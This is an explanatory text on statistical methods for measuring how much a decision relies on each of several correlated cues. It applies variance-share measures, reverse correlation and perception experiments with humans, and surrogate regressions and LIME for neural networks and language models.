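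| Method | Rule A | x1 + 0.1·x2 | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint contribution split in half | 1 and 0 | 0.92 and 0.08 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| LMG | 0.68 and 0.32 | 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| PMVD | 1 and 0 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

LMG gives cue 2 about a third of the variance whether its weight is 0 or 0.1. PMVD divides the variance in proportion to the squared standardised weights, but only when there are two cues.

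PMVD meets the exclusion criterion, but its shares can vary clearly more from sample to sample than LMG shares. Grömping simulated regressions with four predictors and 500 samples for each setting, and found this difference when the predictors were positively correlated. PMVD did better for predictors whose true coefficient was zero, giving them shares that varied very little. She recommends PMVD if exclusion is essential and LMG if the researcher wants a causal interpretation. US patents also limited the use of PMVD, but they had lapsed by 2016, according to the web page for Grömping's software package, *relaimpo*.

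PMVD excludes a cue only if the regression gives it a coefficient of zero. When cue 1 is measured with error of variance 0.25, the regression gives the unused cue 2 a coefficient of 0.33 instead of 0. PMVD then assigns cue 2 about 20% of the explained variance, and LMG assigns it 41%.

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) extends Feldman's idea to models that aren't weighted sums. Cho and Joseph illustrate the difference with a model that adds two independent inputs and 0.001 times a third, which has a correlation of 0.9 with one of the first two. Shapley averaging gives the third input 20% of the variance, while the proportional method gives it less than a millionth. Their method adapts the proportional approach to noisy data by first selecting the inputs that matter and setting the shares of the rest to zero. It assumes that only one smallest set of inputs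 predicts the output as well as all of them do. Two perfectly correlated cues would violate this assumption, because either could replace the other.

### Johnson's relative weights

Jeff Johnson proposed relative weights in 2000 as a measure that a researcher can calculate without fitting every subset of cues. The method has three steps:

1. Replace the cues with orthogonalised cues, which are uncorrelated with each other but as close as possible to the originals.
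2. Divide R² among the orthogonalised cues using their squared correlations with the response.
3. Pass these amounts back to the original cues in proportion to the squared correlations between original and orthogonalised cues.

At a correlation of 0.8, the orthogonalised cues are

z1 = 1.49·x1 − 0.75·x2

z2 = −0.75·x1 + 1.49·x2

Each original cue has a squared correlation of 0.8 with its own orthogonalised version and 0.2 with the other. The output of rule A is x1, so z1 explains 0.8 of its variance and z2 explains 0.2. Passing these amounts back gives

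cue 1: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

cue 2: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

These shares are the same as LMG's, as they always are with two cues. With three or more, the two methods generally differ. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, compared them in simulations with three to ten predictors and a wide range of correlation patterns. A relative weight typically differed from the corresponding dominance weight by 0.01 to 0.02. The two methods put about 97% of pairs of predictors in the same order with three predictors, falling slightly to about 94% with ten.

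Relative weights agreed less well with dominance weights when all the predictors were strongly correlated. Each orthogonalised cue is then related about equally to every original cue, so the third step spreads the variance too evenly. Chang and Chen call this the leveling problem: relative weights underestimate strong predictors and overestimate weak ones. In 324 job performance ratings with seven predictors, the strongest predictor's share was 21.3% by dominance weights and 19.1% by relative weights, and communication skills moved from fifth place to third. In a life satisfaction dataset with five weakly correlated predictors, the rankings were identical and no share differed by more than about half a percentage point.

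Researchers also disagree about whether to use relative weights at all. Thomas and colleagues argued in 2014 that the method's theoretical basis is flawed and that researchers should stop using it. Chang and Chen reply that relative weights are best understood as one of several ways to approximate dominance weights. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a shortcut, but a close approximation to LMG also reproduces the share LMG gives to an unused cue.

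### What question a variance share answers

Suppose someone wants to predict the responses and learns the cues one at a time in a random order. A cue's LMG share is the average increase in R² when they learn that cue. This is useful for deciding which cue to measure when it is unclear which others will be available.

A cue's share of the explained variance depends on how the inputs vary as well as on the rule, so it does not measure how much the rule relies on that cue. Rule A does not rely on cue 2 at all, but cue 2's share rises from 0 when the cues are uncorrelated to 0.32 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.49 at 0.99.

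A small share doesn't mean low reliance either. Suppose the rule is x1 − x2 + x3, where x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.99 and x3 is uncorrelated with both. Changing any one cue by one unit while the others stay fixed changes the output by one unit. But x1 and x2 almost cancel in natural inputs, so LMG gives them 1% each and x3 98%. PMVD gives the same shares, so a method can satisfy exclusion and still be a poor measure of reliance.

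Variance shares also don't predict the effect of an intervention. Under rule B, each cue has a share of 0.45 out of 0.9. If an experimenter holds cue 2 constant while cue 1 varies as before, the variance of the output falls to 0.25, a drop of 0.65 rather than 0.45. Grömping warns that dividing up R² is less useful for choosing interventions than many users assume, because an intervention may change the correlations among predictors as well as the predictor it targets.

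## How perception experiments measure cue weights

Experimenters choose the inputs, so they can control the correlations between cues, which are fixed in a regression on everyday decisions. They can present inputs such as (1, −1), which separate rule A from rule B but are rare in natural data, as often as they like.

### Breaking the correlation by design

The simplest design is factorial crossing, which pairs every value of one cue with every value of the other. If each cue can be −1 or 1, the four inputs are (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1). When these are shown equally often, the correlation between the cues is 0. The effect of a cue is then the average response when it is high minus the average response when it is low. For cue 2, the effect is 0 under rule A, which copies cue 1, and 1 under rule B, which averages the cues.

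Crossing many cues requires many inputs. Four cues with five values each need 625. Experimenters can instead draw each cue's value at random on every trial, independently of the others.

Some cues, such as the sight and sound of a car, have to seem to come from the same object. If an experimenter varied them independently, the car would often look close but sound far away. Experimenters usually use a small cue conflict instead, in which the two cues indicate slightly different distances on some trials but still mostly agree. This lowers the correlation between the cues without removing it.

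A car's distance is its speed multiplied by the time until it arrives, so an experiment cannot vary all three independently. Pairing every speed with every arrival time makes those two cues uncorrelated, but both remain correlated with distance.

### Recovering the weights from choices

Most of these experiments assume a simple observer model. The observer forms a weighted sum of the cues, and internal noise, meaning random variation inside the observer, is added to it:

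d = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + noise

The observer answers "yes" if d is above a criterion and "no" otherwise. Reverse correlation estimates the weights by varying the stimulus at random and relating the variations to the responses. In the simplest version, the researcher subtracts each cue's average value on "no" trials from its average value on "yes" trials.

This works because of how the cues relate to d. If d turns out high, each cue was probably somewhat high too, in proportion to its covariance with d (the average product of their deviations from their means). When the cues are independent, the covariance of cue i with d is its weight times its own variance, wi·si². For normally distributed cues and a criterion in the middle, the difference between the two averages is

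Ki ≈ 1.6·wi·si² / σd

where σd is the standard deviation of d, including the noise. Since σd is the same for every cue, the ratio of K1 to K2 equals the ratio of the weights if the cues have equal variance. The absolute size of the weights remains unknown. An observer whose weights, noise and criterion were all ten times as large would make exactly the same choices.

For rule A with independent cues and no noise, K is 1.6 for cue 1 and 0 for cue 2. Adding noise with a variance of 3 halves K for cue 1 to 0.8 and leaves it at 0 for cue 2. If the cues keep their natural correlation of 0.8, the noiseless values are 1.6 and 1.28. Cue 2 looks almost as influential as cue 1 because the two tend to be high together, even though cue 1 alone determines every response. A regression of the choices on both cues can correct for this, but the estimated weights are less certain.

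People find it hard to compare the loudness of two target tones when a loud tone, called a masker, comes just before each one. The maskers might make perception of the targets noisier, or listeners might let the maskers' loudness influence their answers. The observer model in Oberfeld, Stahn and Kuta (2014), *Why Do Forward Maskers Affect Auditory Intensity Discrimination?*, separates these two explanations.

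Seven listeners heard a masker and a target, then another masker and another target, and chose the louder target. Their instructions were to ignore the maskers. The researchers drew the levels of all four tones independently on every trial, with a standard deviation of 2.5 decibels, and fitted this decision variable:

d = (wM2·M2 + wT2·T2) − (wM1·M1 + wT1·T1) + noise

Here M and T are the levels of the maskers and targets in the first and second pair. More noise would weaken the relation between the answer and every tone but would not change the ratios of the weights, so the fit can estimate the noise and the relative weights separately.

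The maskers raised the internal noise only slightly, but listeners gave them considerable weight. When the targets were quieter than the maskers and both seemed to come from the same side of the head, listeners weighted the maskers about as heavily as the targets. The ratio of masker weights to target weights accounted for 72% of the variance in how much the maskers impaired performance. The maskers contained no information about the right answer, so listeners were relying heavily on an uninformative cue.

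A weight of this kind reflects the whole process from stimulus to response. Oberfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a positive masker weight could mean either that listeners included the masker's loudness in their decision or that the masker made the target itself sound louder.

### Weights that depend on reliability

An observer's weights may change with the quality of the cues. Suppose sound and vision each give a noisy estimate of the same quantity, with error variances σA² and σV². If the errors are independent, an average that gives sound the weight w and vision the weight 1 − w has the variance

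w²·σA² + (1 − w)²·σV²

This is smallest when each cue's weight is proportional to its reliability, defined as 1 divided by its error variance:

w = (1/σA²) / (1/σA² + 1/σV²)

The variance of the combined estimate is then σA²·σV² / (σA² + σV²), which is lower than that of either cue alone. In this model, the errors in perceiving the two cues on a single trial are independent. The cues themselves can still be highly correlated across trials, and combining them is useful because both follow the same quantity.

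*Neural correlates of multisensory reliability and perceptual weights emerge at early latencies* (Boyle, Kayser and Kayser, 2017) compared these ideal weights with the ones people use. Twenty participants judged whether a stream of clicks, flashes or both was faster than a standard stream of 11 events per second. The flashes were either clear or faint. The median noise was 2.19 events per second for clicks, 2.87 for clear flashes and 4.55 for faint flashes.

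With clear flashes, the ideal weight for sound is (1/2.19²) / (1/2.19² + 1/2.87²) ≈ 0.63. With faint flashes, it rises to 0.81.

To measure the actual weights, Boyle and colleagues used cue conflicts in which the flashes were two events per second faster or slower than the clicks. Suppose the flashes are faster and the average of the two rates is m. The clicks then have a rate of m − 1 and the flashes m + 1, so an observer who gives sound the weight w perceives a rate of m + 1 − 2w. This matches the standard of 11 when m = 10 + 2w. The matching average is therefore 11 for an observer with equal weights and 12 for one who relies only on sound. Comparing this matching average with the one from trials without conflict removes the effect of any general tendency to favour one answer.

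The table applies these formulas to the group medians, so it only approximates what individual participants did.

| | Clear flashes | Faint flashes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal weight of sound | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Weight of sound from cue conflicts | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ideal noise with both cues | 1.74 | 1.97 |
| Measured noise with both cues | 1.98 | 2.29 |

Participants relied on sound more than an ideal observer would have when the flashes were clear, and seeing the flashes as well as hearing the clicks did not make them significantly more precise. Only 11 of the 20 gave sound more weight when the flashes became faint, and the average shift was not statistically significant. A second analysis, which regressed choices on the number of clicks and flashes presented up to each moment, found a significant shift in the expected direction. Boyle and colleagues suggest that the regression may be more sensitive.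 The reliability formula describes how an ideal observer would weight the cues, so it can't replace measuring what a particular person does.

People may also need long experience with a cue before they combine it with others. In Kristiansen, Scheller and colleagues (2025), *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, thirty participants compared the weights of jars of sand by looking, by holding, or by doing both. Judgements were more precise with both cues than with the better single cue, though less precise than the ideal. In a second experiment, the visual cue was the angle of lines printed on the jar, and thirty different participants learned in about an hour how the angle corresponded to weight. They could judge weight from the lines alone about as well as participants usually could by holding the jar, but having both cues gave no significant benefit.

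### When evidence arrives over time

Researchers also use reverse correlation to find out which moments of a changing stimulus influence a decision. They group the trials by which of the two choices the observer made, average the stimulus at each moment within each group, and subtract one average from the other. The resulting curve is called a psychophysical kernel. A kernel that falls over time suggests that the observer gives less weight to later evidence.

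Okazawa, Sha and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes*, found that this reading is often wrong. They used a model in which an observer adds up weighted evidence until the total reaches an upper bound B or a lower bound −B, each of which triggers one of the two choices. In the simplest version, with a constant bound and an immediate response, the kernel at time t is

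K(t) = 2·σs²·w(t) / B

where σs² is the variance of the stimulus and w(t) is the weight at that moment. So adding up evidence and stopping at a bound do not by themselves distort the shape of the kernel. They do affect its size, since a more cautious observer with a higher bound has a smaller kernel even if the weights are the same.

The kernel is distorted when the researcher doesn't know when each decision was made. Many experiments show the stimulus for a fixed time, and participants may decide before it ends. Evidence shown after a decision can't influence it, so the kernel falls towards the end of the stimulus even if the weights are constant. Letting participants respond when they are ready helps, but they still take time to press a button after deciding. If this delay varies from trial to trial, the researcher can't correct for it by cutting the same amount from the end of each stimulus.

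A bound that falls over time, perhaps because the observer feels increasing urgency, makes the kernel rise. If the observer gradually loses earlier evidence, early moments look less important than they were when they occurred. Okazawa and colleagues simulated observers with constant weights and obtained falling, rising and flat kernels by changing only the bounds, delays and loss of evidence.

They then tested the model on people. Thirteen participants judged the direction of moving dots, and nine decided which of two people a face resembled while its eyes, nose and mouth changed independently about nine times a second. Both experiments produced kernels that fell after the stimulus began. A model with constant weights, fitted to the choices and response times, predicted the kernels reasonably well, with an R² of 0.57 for the dots and 0.74 for the faces. When the researchers allowed the weights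 to change over time, they found constant weights in 12 of the 13 participants who judged dots and all nine who judged faces.

The face experiment also found that the eyes influenced choices more than the nose or mouth did. Comparing features is more reliable than comparing early and late evidence, because the bound and the delays affect all three features alike.

### Judging when a car will arrive

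The time-to-collision study by DeLucia and colleagues combined factorial crossing with small cue conflicts. It compared 25 people whose central vision was damaged by macular degeneration in both eyes with 25 people with normal vision. The first group's average age was 78 and the second's was 68. Participants wore a virtual reality headset and sat inside a ring of 16 loudspeakers. A vehicle approached for three seconds and disappeared, and they pressed a button when they thought it would have reached them. The analysis excluded all data from one participant with impaired vision and another participant's data from the trials with sound.

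On visual trials, the researchers crossed nine arrival times with five speeds and two vehicles, a small car and a truck, which gave 90 trials. On auditory trials, they replaced the two vehicles with two volumes 15 decibels apart.

To create cue conflicts in the audiovisual trials, the researchers started with arrival times of 1.5, 3.25 and 5 seconds and shifted the visual and auditory times in opposite directions by 0.375, 0.5 or 0.7 seconds each. For example, a car could look 1.125 seconds away but sound 1.875 seconds away. Including the pairs without conflict, there were nine combinations of arrival times. The researchers crossed these with ten combinations of visual and auditory speed, two vehicles and two volumes, giving 360 trials.

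The conflicts reduced the correlation much less than full crossing would have. Across the nine combinations, the correlation was 0.83 between the visual and auditory arrival times, close to that in the two-cue example, and 0.71 between the two speeds. On the visual trials, crossing made speed and arrival time uncorrelated, but distance still correlated at about 0.76 with arrival time and 0.59 with speed. Distance and optical size correlated at about 0.97, because distance varied much more than the sizes of the two vehicles did. These correlations produced the condition indices of up to 21 mentioned earlier.

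DeLucia and colleagues compared three measures of each cue's importance: its standardised regression coefficient, its general dominance weight (its average contribution to explained variance), and how often the lasso kept it in the model. They entered optical size and sound level as reciprocals, so that a higher value of any cue normally went with a later arrival.

On visual trials, optical size had a high dominance weight even though its average coefficient did not differ significantly from zero. Whether the two groups appeared to use the cues differently also depended on the index. The table gives the p-value for each comparison, which is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups' patterns were the same.

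| Trials | Coefficients | Dominance weights | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.186 | 0.002 | 0.063 |
| Auditory | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Audiovisual | 0.16 | 0.035 | 0.048 |

The dominance weights differed significantly between the groups on visual trials at the 0.05 level, but the regression coefficients did not. These results don't necessarily conflict, because collinearity makes individual coefficients uncertain and a real difference between groups harder to detect. Dominance weights vary less because correlated cues share credit.

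Dominance weights split credit among correlated cues, so they are a poor measure of reliance on one cue, but they can still be good evidence that two groups follow different decision rules. Everyone received the same combinations of cues, so if both groups had used the same weighted sum, their relative dominance weights would have differed only by chance. Extra noise in one group would lower all its dominance weights by the same factor, and the researchers removed such overall differences before comparing the groups.

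It is less clear which cues made the difference. According to the dominance weights, participants with impaired vision relied less on arrival time and more on distance than those with normal vision. The lasso ranked the cues in the same order as the dominance weights for participants with normal vision, but ranked optical size above distance for those with impaired vision. It also kept optical size significantly more often in the impaired group (p = 0.046), while there was no significant difference for distance. Distance and optical size had a correlation of about 0.97, so the safest conclusion is that participants with impaired vision relied more on one or both of them.

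The factorial part of the design allows a more direct check of whether participants used size, because replacing the car with the truck changes optical size but not speed, distance or arrival time. On visual trials, participants expected the truck to arrive earlier than the car (p = 0.001), so they relied on size to some extent, even though its average regression coefficient was indistinguishable from zero.

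On audiovisual trials, this check conflicts with the dominance weights for two cues. Optical size had the third-highest dominance weight of the eight cues, but replacing the car with the truck had no significant effect on the average estimate (p = 0.92). DeLucia and colleagues call the dominance weight of sound level surprisingly small, but turning up the volume made participants expect an earlier arrival (p < 0.001). This is probably because optical size received credit for its close correlation with distance, whereas much of the variation in sound level came from the volume setting, which was unrelated to the other cues. The check is imperfect because a truck also looks different from a car, and participants may have allowed for its greater size.

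The groups relied on different cues, but their average errors were similar on all three kinds of trial. Six participants had damage to the central retina in both eyes. Their pattern of weights differed more clearly from that of people with normal vision, but six people are too few for a firm conclusion.

### What correlation alone would produce

A dominance weight above zero is hard to interpret without knowing how large the weight would be if the person ignored the cue. Sudkamp, Bocian and Souto (2021) addressed this problem in *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival* by simulating an observer who uses only one cue.

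In one experiment, 15 participants, including two of the researchers, watched two approaching cars one after the other. In one session they judged which car was faster, and in another which would arrive earlier. The researchers combined each of nine speeds with each of nine arrival times and calculated dominance weights for speed, arrival time, starting distance and final distance.

No regression could have given all four cues separate weights, because speed, starting distance and final distance were perfectly collinear. Each car was visible for three seconds, so its starting distance was always its final distance plus the distance it travelled in that time. Dominance weights can still be calculated, because they require only the R² of each subset of cues (or a similar measure for yes-or-no choices), which remains well defined.

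The simulated observer responded only to the cue named in the instructions, with random noise that Sudkamp and colleagues matched to each participant's consistency. The table shows the average dominance weights when the task was to judge arrival time.

| Cue | Participants | Simulated observer |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival time | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Starting distance | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Final distance | 0.11 | 0.08 |

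The participants' weights for the two distances add up to 0.19, more than the 0.15 for arrival time, but this doesn't show that they judged arrival mainly by distance. In the simulation, an observer who ignores distance still gets distance weights totalling 0.14, so only about a quarter of the participants' total needs another explanation. Even that excess is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for starting distance overlap. The lower weight for arrival time is stronger evidence that people also used something else.

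When participants judged speed, arrival time had a dominance weight of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the baseline, a simulated observer, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Since speed and arrival time varied independently, this suggests that cars arriving sooner seemed faster.

Likewise, in the two-cue example, rule A gives the unused cue 2 a dominance weight of 0.32, so a participant's score of 0.32 for cue 2 is not evidence that they use it. The baseline needs to include the right amount of noise. If noise accounts for half the variance in the responses, the scores under rule A fall to 0.34 for cue 1 and 0.16 for cue 2.

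DeLucia and colleagues did not report a baseline of this kind, but their design makes one easy to calculate. Suppose a participant responds only to arrival time on the 90 visual trials. If distance is speed times arrival time and optical size is vehicle size divided by distance, the explained variance divides as follows:

- arrival time: 49%
- distance: 23%
- optical size: 21%
- speed: 7%

We should therefore expect a substantial dominance weight for optical size even from someone who ignores it. In the group with impaired vision, however, the weights for distance and optical size were close to the weight for arrival time, whereas in this calculation each is less than half of it. Correlation alone can't explain this difference, which supports the view that this group really relied on distance or size.

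The link between speed and distance may also explain why DeLucia and colleagues found a positive coefficient for speed on visual trials, which puzzled them. Their vehicles were also visible for three seconds. If participants relied partly on how far away the vehicle was when it first appeared, a regression on final distance and speed would give both cues positive weights. DeLucia and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they could not have done so by adding starting distance to the regression, because it is perfectly collinear with final distance and speed.

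### Speech with its natural correlations

Speech researchers face the same problem with many more cues. *Modeling the Development of Audiovisual Cue Integration in Speech Perception* mentions the phonetician Leigh Lisker's list of 16 cues to whether a consonant in the middle of an English word is voiced, as in "rabid", or not, as in "rapid". Children weight cues differently from adults, and for some consonants, infants seem to rely more on how the sound changes over time than on its average frequency.

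One approach is to synthesise speech and vary two or three of the cues independently. But the researcher has to decide in advance which cues matter, and synthetic speech can sound unnatural, so listeners may rely on different cues than they do in conversation.

The alternative is to use recordings and leave the correlations as they are. *What information is necessary for speech categorization?* (McMurray and Jongman, 2011) used recordings of 2,880 fricatives, consonants such as "f" and "s" made by forcing air through a narrow gap. The recordings covered many speakers and neighbouring vowels. The researchers measured 24 cues in each recording and played some of them to listeners.

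Computing dominance weights for 24 cues would require more than 16 million regressions. McMurray and Jongman instead compared whole models of how listeners categorise sounds. The models differed in how many cues they used and in whether they compensated for context. To compensate, a model takes each cue relative to what a listener would expect, for instance from that speaker, rather than as measured.

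Compensation matters for cue weights because it changes the correlations between cues. Suppose two standardised cues are each the sum of a part that depends on the speaker, with variance 0.8, and an independent part that depends on the consonant, with variance 0.2. The speaker's part is the same for both cues, so their correlation is 0.8. Once a listener subtracts the speaker's part, the correlation is 0.

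Suppose the listener subtracts the speaker's part from cue 1, responds to what remains, and ignores cue 2. A regression on the two uncorrected cues would give them weights of 0.56 and −0.44. Cue 2 gets a large negative weight because the regression uses it to estimate and subtract the speaker's part. Researchers therefore can't learn much from the weights unless they know which version of each cue the listener uses.

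To estimate which cues listeners rely on in natural recordings, researchers have to fit the model to the listeners' answers, including their mistakes. A model that predicts the consonant the speaker intended measures only the information in the cues.

### Does breaking the correlation change the weights?

Experiments that break the natural correlations between cues may not measure the weights people normally use. People learned those weights in a world where cues usually agree, and they may use different ones when cues conflict. For example, if a car's sound doesn't match its appearance, a participant might treat the sound as coming from another car and ignore it.

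There is good evidence that weights depend on whether cues seem to belong together. Oberfeld and colleagues made the maskers seem to come from the other side of the head using only a tiny difference in timing between the ears, so the sound reaching each ear was otherwise the same. Listeners then gave the maskers less weight when the targets were quieter than the maskers. The researchers attribute this to attention, since a sound is easier to ignore when it seems to be a separate object.

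In the car study, sight and sound matched in both speed and arrival time on only 24 of the 360 audiovisual trials. On conflict trials, the two arrival times differed by 0.75 to 1.4 seconds. Participants in the study by Sudkamp and colleagues could typically tell two arrival times apart if they differed by about 0.72 seconds. Those participants did a different task, comparing two cars by sight, but their result suggests that at least some of the conflicts were large enough to notice.

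Random variation can also make a cue less useful than it is outside the laboratory. DeLucia and colleagues varied the volume by 15 decibels, independently of distance, but cite differences of 4 to 6 decibels between a small petrol car and an electric one. Participants may have learned to trust loudness less. But the researchers suggest that the large range may also have increased the measured importance of loudness, by giving it more opportunity to affect the responses. Both could be true, because loudness can explain more of the total variance even if each decibel has less effect.

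Other evidence suggests that people don't abandon their usual weights so easily. When the clicks and flashes in the study by Boyle and colleagues disagreed, participants received feedback based on the average of the two rates. This feedback rewarded equal weights, but sound still had a weight of about 0.8 across sessions totaling roughly 2,000 trials.

An experimenter can test the objection by using conflicts of several sizes. If the ratio of the weights stays the same as the conflicts shrink, it probably also holds when the cues agree. If the ratio changes, no single set of weights describes the decision rule, and the smallest conflicts give the weights closest to those in everyday use.

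But small conflicts require many more trials. Halving every difference between the visual and auditory arrival times in the car study would raise the correlation between the two times from 0.83 to 0.95. To estimate the two weights as precisely as before, each participant would need about 3.5 times as many trials, which would take more than two and a half hours instead of 45 minutes.

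## Regressing a network's decisions on named cues

Researchers can fit the same regressions to a neural network as to a person. They choose named cues, such as the length of a text or the speed of an object in a video, measure them on every input, and regress the network's outputs on them. The fitted regression is a surrogate model, meaning a simple, interpretable model that approximates a complex one (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, 2026).

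The network receives pixels or pieces of words, not the named cues, so the researcher has to guess which properties it extracts from this input. Omitted and badly measured cues bias the regression weights, just as they do in regressions of people's decisions.

### How a network differs from a human observer

Many networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. If a regression explains 77% of the variance in such a network's outputs, the other 23% must come from missing or badly measured cues, or from a rule that isn't a weighted sum. In a person's responses, the unexplained variance may simply be noise.

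When a network's decision rule is exactly a weighted sum of the measured cues, correlation between the cues doesn't make the weights uncertain, because the output has no noise. With two cues, the unknowns are two weights and an intercept, so three inputs determine them exactly, even at a correlation of 0.99, as long as the inputs don't lie on a straight line. But most networks are nonlinear, and the part of the output that a weighted sum can't fit makes the weights uncertain in much the same way as noise.

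Researchers can also run a network on as many inputs as they like, but repeated questions about the same items add less information than questions about new ones. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked large language models (LLMs), networks that generate text, to choose between two names, two numbers or two fictional cities. They made 200 pairs of each kind and presented every pair in both orders with 50 wordings of the question, for a total of 20,000 choices per kind. Their significance tests treated these as 200 observations, one per pair, because a model's answers about the same pair are correlated.

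### Yes-or-no outputs without noise

Like a person who follows one cue without noise, a deterministic network can leave logistic regression with no finite best weight. This happens when a weighted sum of the cues predicts every answer perfectly, which statisticians call complete separation. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever x1 is above zero. A logistic regression with weight w on cue 1 gives the input x1 = 0.5 the following probability of a "yes":

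1 / (1 + e^(−0.5·w))

The probability of a "yes" at x1 = 0.5 is 73% for w = 2, 99.3% for w = 10 and 99.995% for w = 20. The probability of a "no" at x1 = −0.5 rises in the same way. Fitting software stops at some large value of w that depends on its stopping rule, not on the network.

A small sample may not determine even the ratio of the weights. If x1 + 0.1·x2 has the same sign as x1 for every input in the sample, it separates the answers just as well as x1 alone.

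The best solution is usually to regress the network's score instead of its answer. A classifier typically computes a score for each possible answer and chooses the highest, so the researcher can use the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores as the response variable. If that difference is x1, ordinary least squares gives x1 a weight of 1 and the other cue a weight of 0. Unlike the answer, the score also distinguishes close decisions from clear ones.

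If only the answers are available, a penalty keeps the weights finite. For cues with a correlation of 0.8 and unlimited data, a ridge penalty of (λ/2)·(w1² + w2²) on top of the average logistic loss gives these weights:

| Penalty λ | Weight of cue 1 | Weight of cue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 0.4 |

The size of the weights depends mainly on the penalty. Cue 2 gets a positive weight only because it is correlated with cue 1.

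Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a researcher can estimate the probability of each answer by repeating the question. But the answers may hardly vary. For *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), researchers asked a language model four times for each choice between two texts, and all four answers agreed for 73% to 79% of the prompts. Unanimous answers would make the estimated log-odds infinite, so the researchers capped them at log 9, a probability of 0.9. The cap makes very strong preferences look the same as fairly strong ones, so a regression on the capped values would tend to underestimate the effects of the cues behind the strongest preferences.

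### The same rule can have different weights

Linear weights can change when the inputs change, even if the network doesn't. Suppose a network multiplies two cues:

f = x1·x2

Raising x1 by 1 changes the output by x2, so how much the output relies on cue 1 depends on the value of cue 2. If both cues are normally distributed with mean 0, positive and negative values of x2 cancel. Least squares then gives both cues a weight of 0, although the output depends entirely on them.

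Now suppose the researcher chooses inputs with a mean of 1 for each cue. If z1 and z2 are the deviations from those means, the output is

f = (1 + z1)·(1 + z2) = 1 + z1 + z2 + z1·z2

For normally distributed cues, z1·z2 is uncorrelated with both z1 and z2, so least squares gives both cues a weight of 1. If the means were −1, both weights would be −1. Whenever the cues are normally distributed, each weight equals the rule's average slope with respect to that cue over the chosen inputs.

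Adding the product of the two cues as an extra predictor, called an interaction term, solves the problem in this example. A regression on x1, x2 and x1·x2 gives weights of 0, 0 and 1 for both sets of inputs. But if the cues have a mean of 1 and the researcher standardises them before multiplying, the weights become 1, 1 and 1. The weight of cue 1 is now its slope when cue 2 is at its average, so it still depends on the inputs. Only the interaction weight is the same in both cases.

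Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, report that the language model Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score. A regression on those scores would give almost any cue a weight near zero. Yet when asked to list defects without giving a score, the model listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. Its scores also separated good from bad items when it judged code reviews. The near-zero weights would correctly describe how it scores proposals, but they would be a poor guide to what it can detect or how it scores other material.

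### Why a high fit does not identify the rule

Adding interactions quickly makes a surrogate complicated. Thirty-seven cues form 666 pairs, and a regression with hundreds of predictors can fit accidental patterns in the data. Researchers therefore measure held-out fit, the R² or accuracy on inputs not used to estimate the weights. Held-out R² can be negative, which means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average.

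A poor fit on held-out data means the regression's weights describe little of the network's behaviour. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to predict a language model's preferences from features of conversations. The regression's held-out F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, was only 0.61, and no coefficient differed significantly from zero.

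A surrogate needs a good held-out fit, but when cues are correlated, a good fit doesn't establish that its weights are right. Rule B, for example, gives both cues a weight of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, a surrogate with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 explains 98% of the variance in the rule's output, and one that uses only cue 1, with a weight of 0.9, explains 90%. The figures are the same on new natural inputs, because the cues are just as correlated there.

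A stricter test of a surrogate is to change the correlation between the cues. The R² of the surrogate that uses only cue 1 falls from 0.90 to 0.18 on inputs with uncorrelated cues, and to −6.3 on inputs with a correlation of −0.8. If the network is nonlinear, it may behave differently on these off-distribution inputs than on the original ones.

Higgs and colleagues show that a network's sensitivity to its inputs can be wrong even when its forecasts are almost perfect. They trained a neural network to forecast the three variables of Lorenz's 1963 equations, a simple chaotic system that meteorologists use as a test case. The network reached an R² of 0.9999 on held-out data. Because the researchers knew the equations, they could calculate how much the true outcome depended on each variable. The network's sensitivity to its inputs could differ most from these values where its forecasts were best.

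### LIME fits a regression around one input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one decision at a time. It works as follows:

1. Make many variants of the input, for example by removing words, covering parts of an image or drawing new values for numerical features.
2. Run the network on each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance from the original input.
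4. Fit a weighted regression to the outputs, usually with a limit on the number of features, and report its coefficients.

A regression on close variants of a single input allows the weights to differ from one input to another. For the rule f = x1·x2, the weights near the input (2, −1) are about −1 for cue 1 and 2 for cue 2, which are the slopes of the rule at that point.

LIME's standard software for numerical data varies each feature independently. This breaks the correlation between cues, so LIME easily finds weights of 1 and 0 for rule A. But many of the variants combine values that rarely occur together, and the outputs for these variants also affect the explanation.

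A network might copy cue 1 when the cues differ by at most 2, and cue 2 otherwise. At a correlation of 0.8, it copies cue 1 for 99.8% of natural inputs. When the cues vary independently, it copies cue 2 for 16% of variants. The table shows the regression weights with unlimited data. The last two rows are for explanations of the network's decision on the average input, (0, 0).

| Inputs used for the regression | Weight of cue 1 | Weight of cue 2 |
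|---|---|---|
| Natural inputs | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Independent variants, all weighted equally | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Independent variants, weighted by e^(−distance²) | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Without distance weighting, cue 2 appears to matter more than cue 1, even though the network almost never follows cue 2 on natural inputs. Weighting by distance reduces this error, but the result then depends on how quickly the weights fall, which the analyst must choose.

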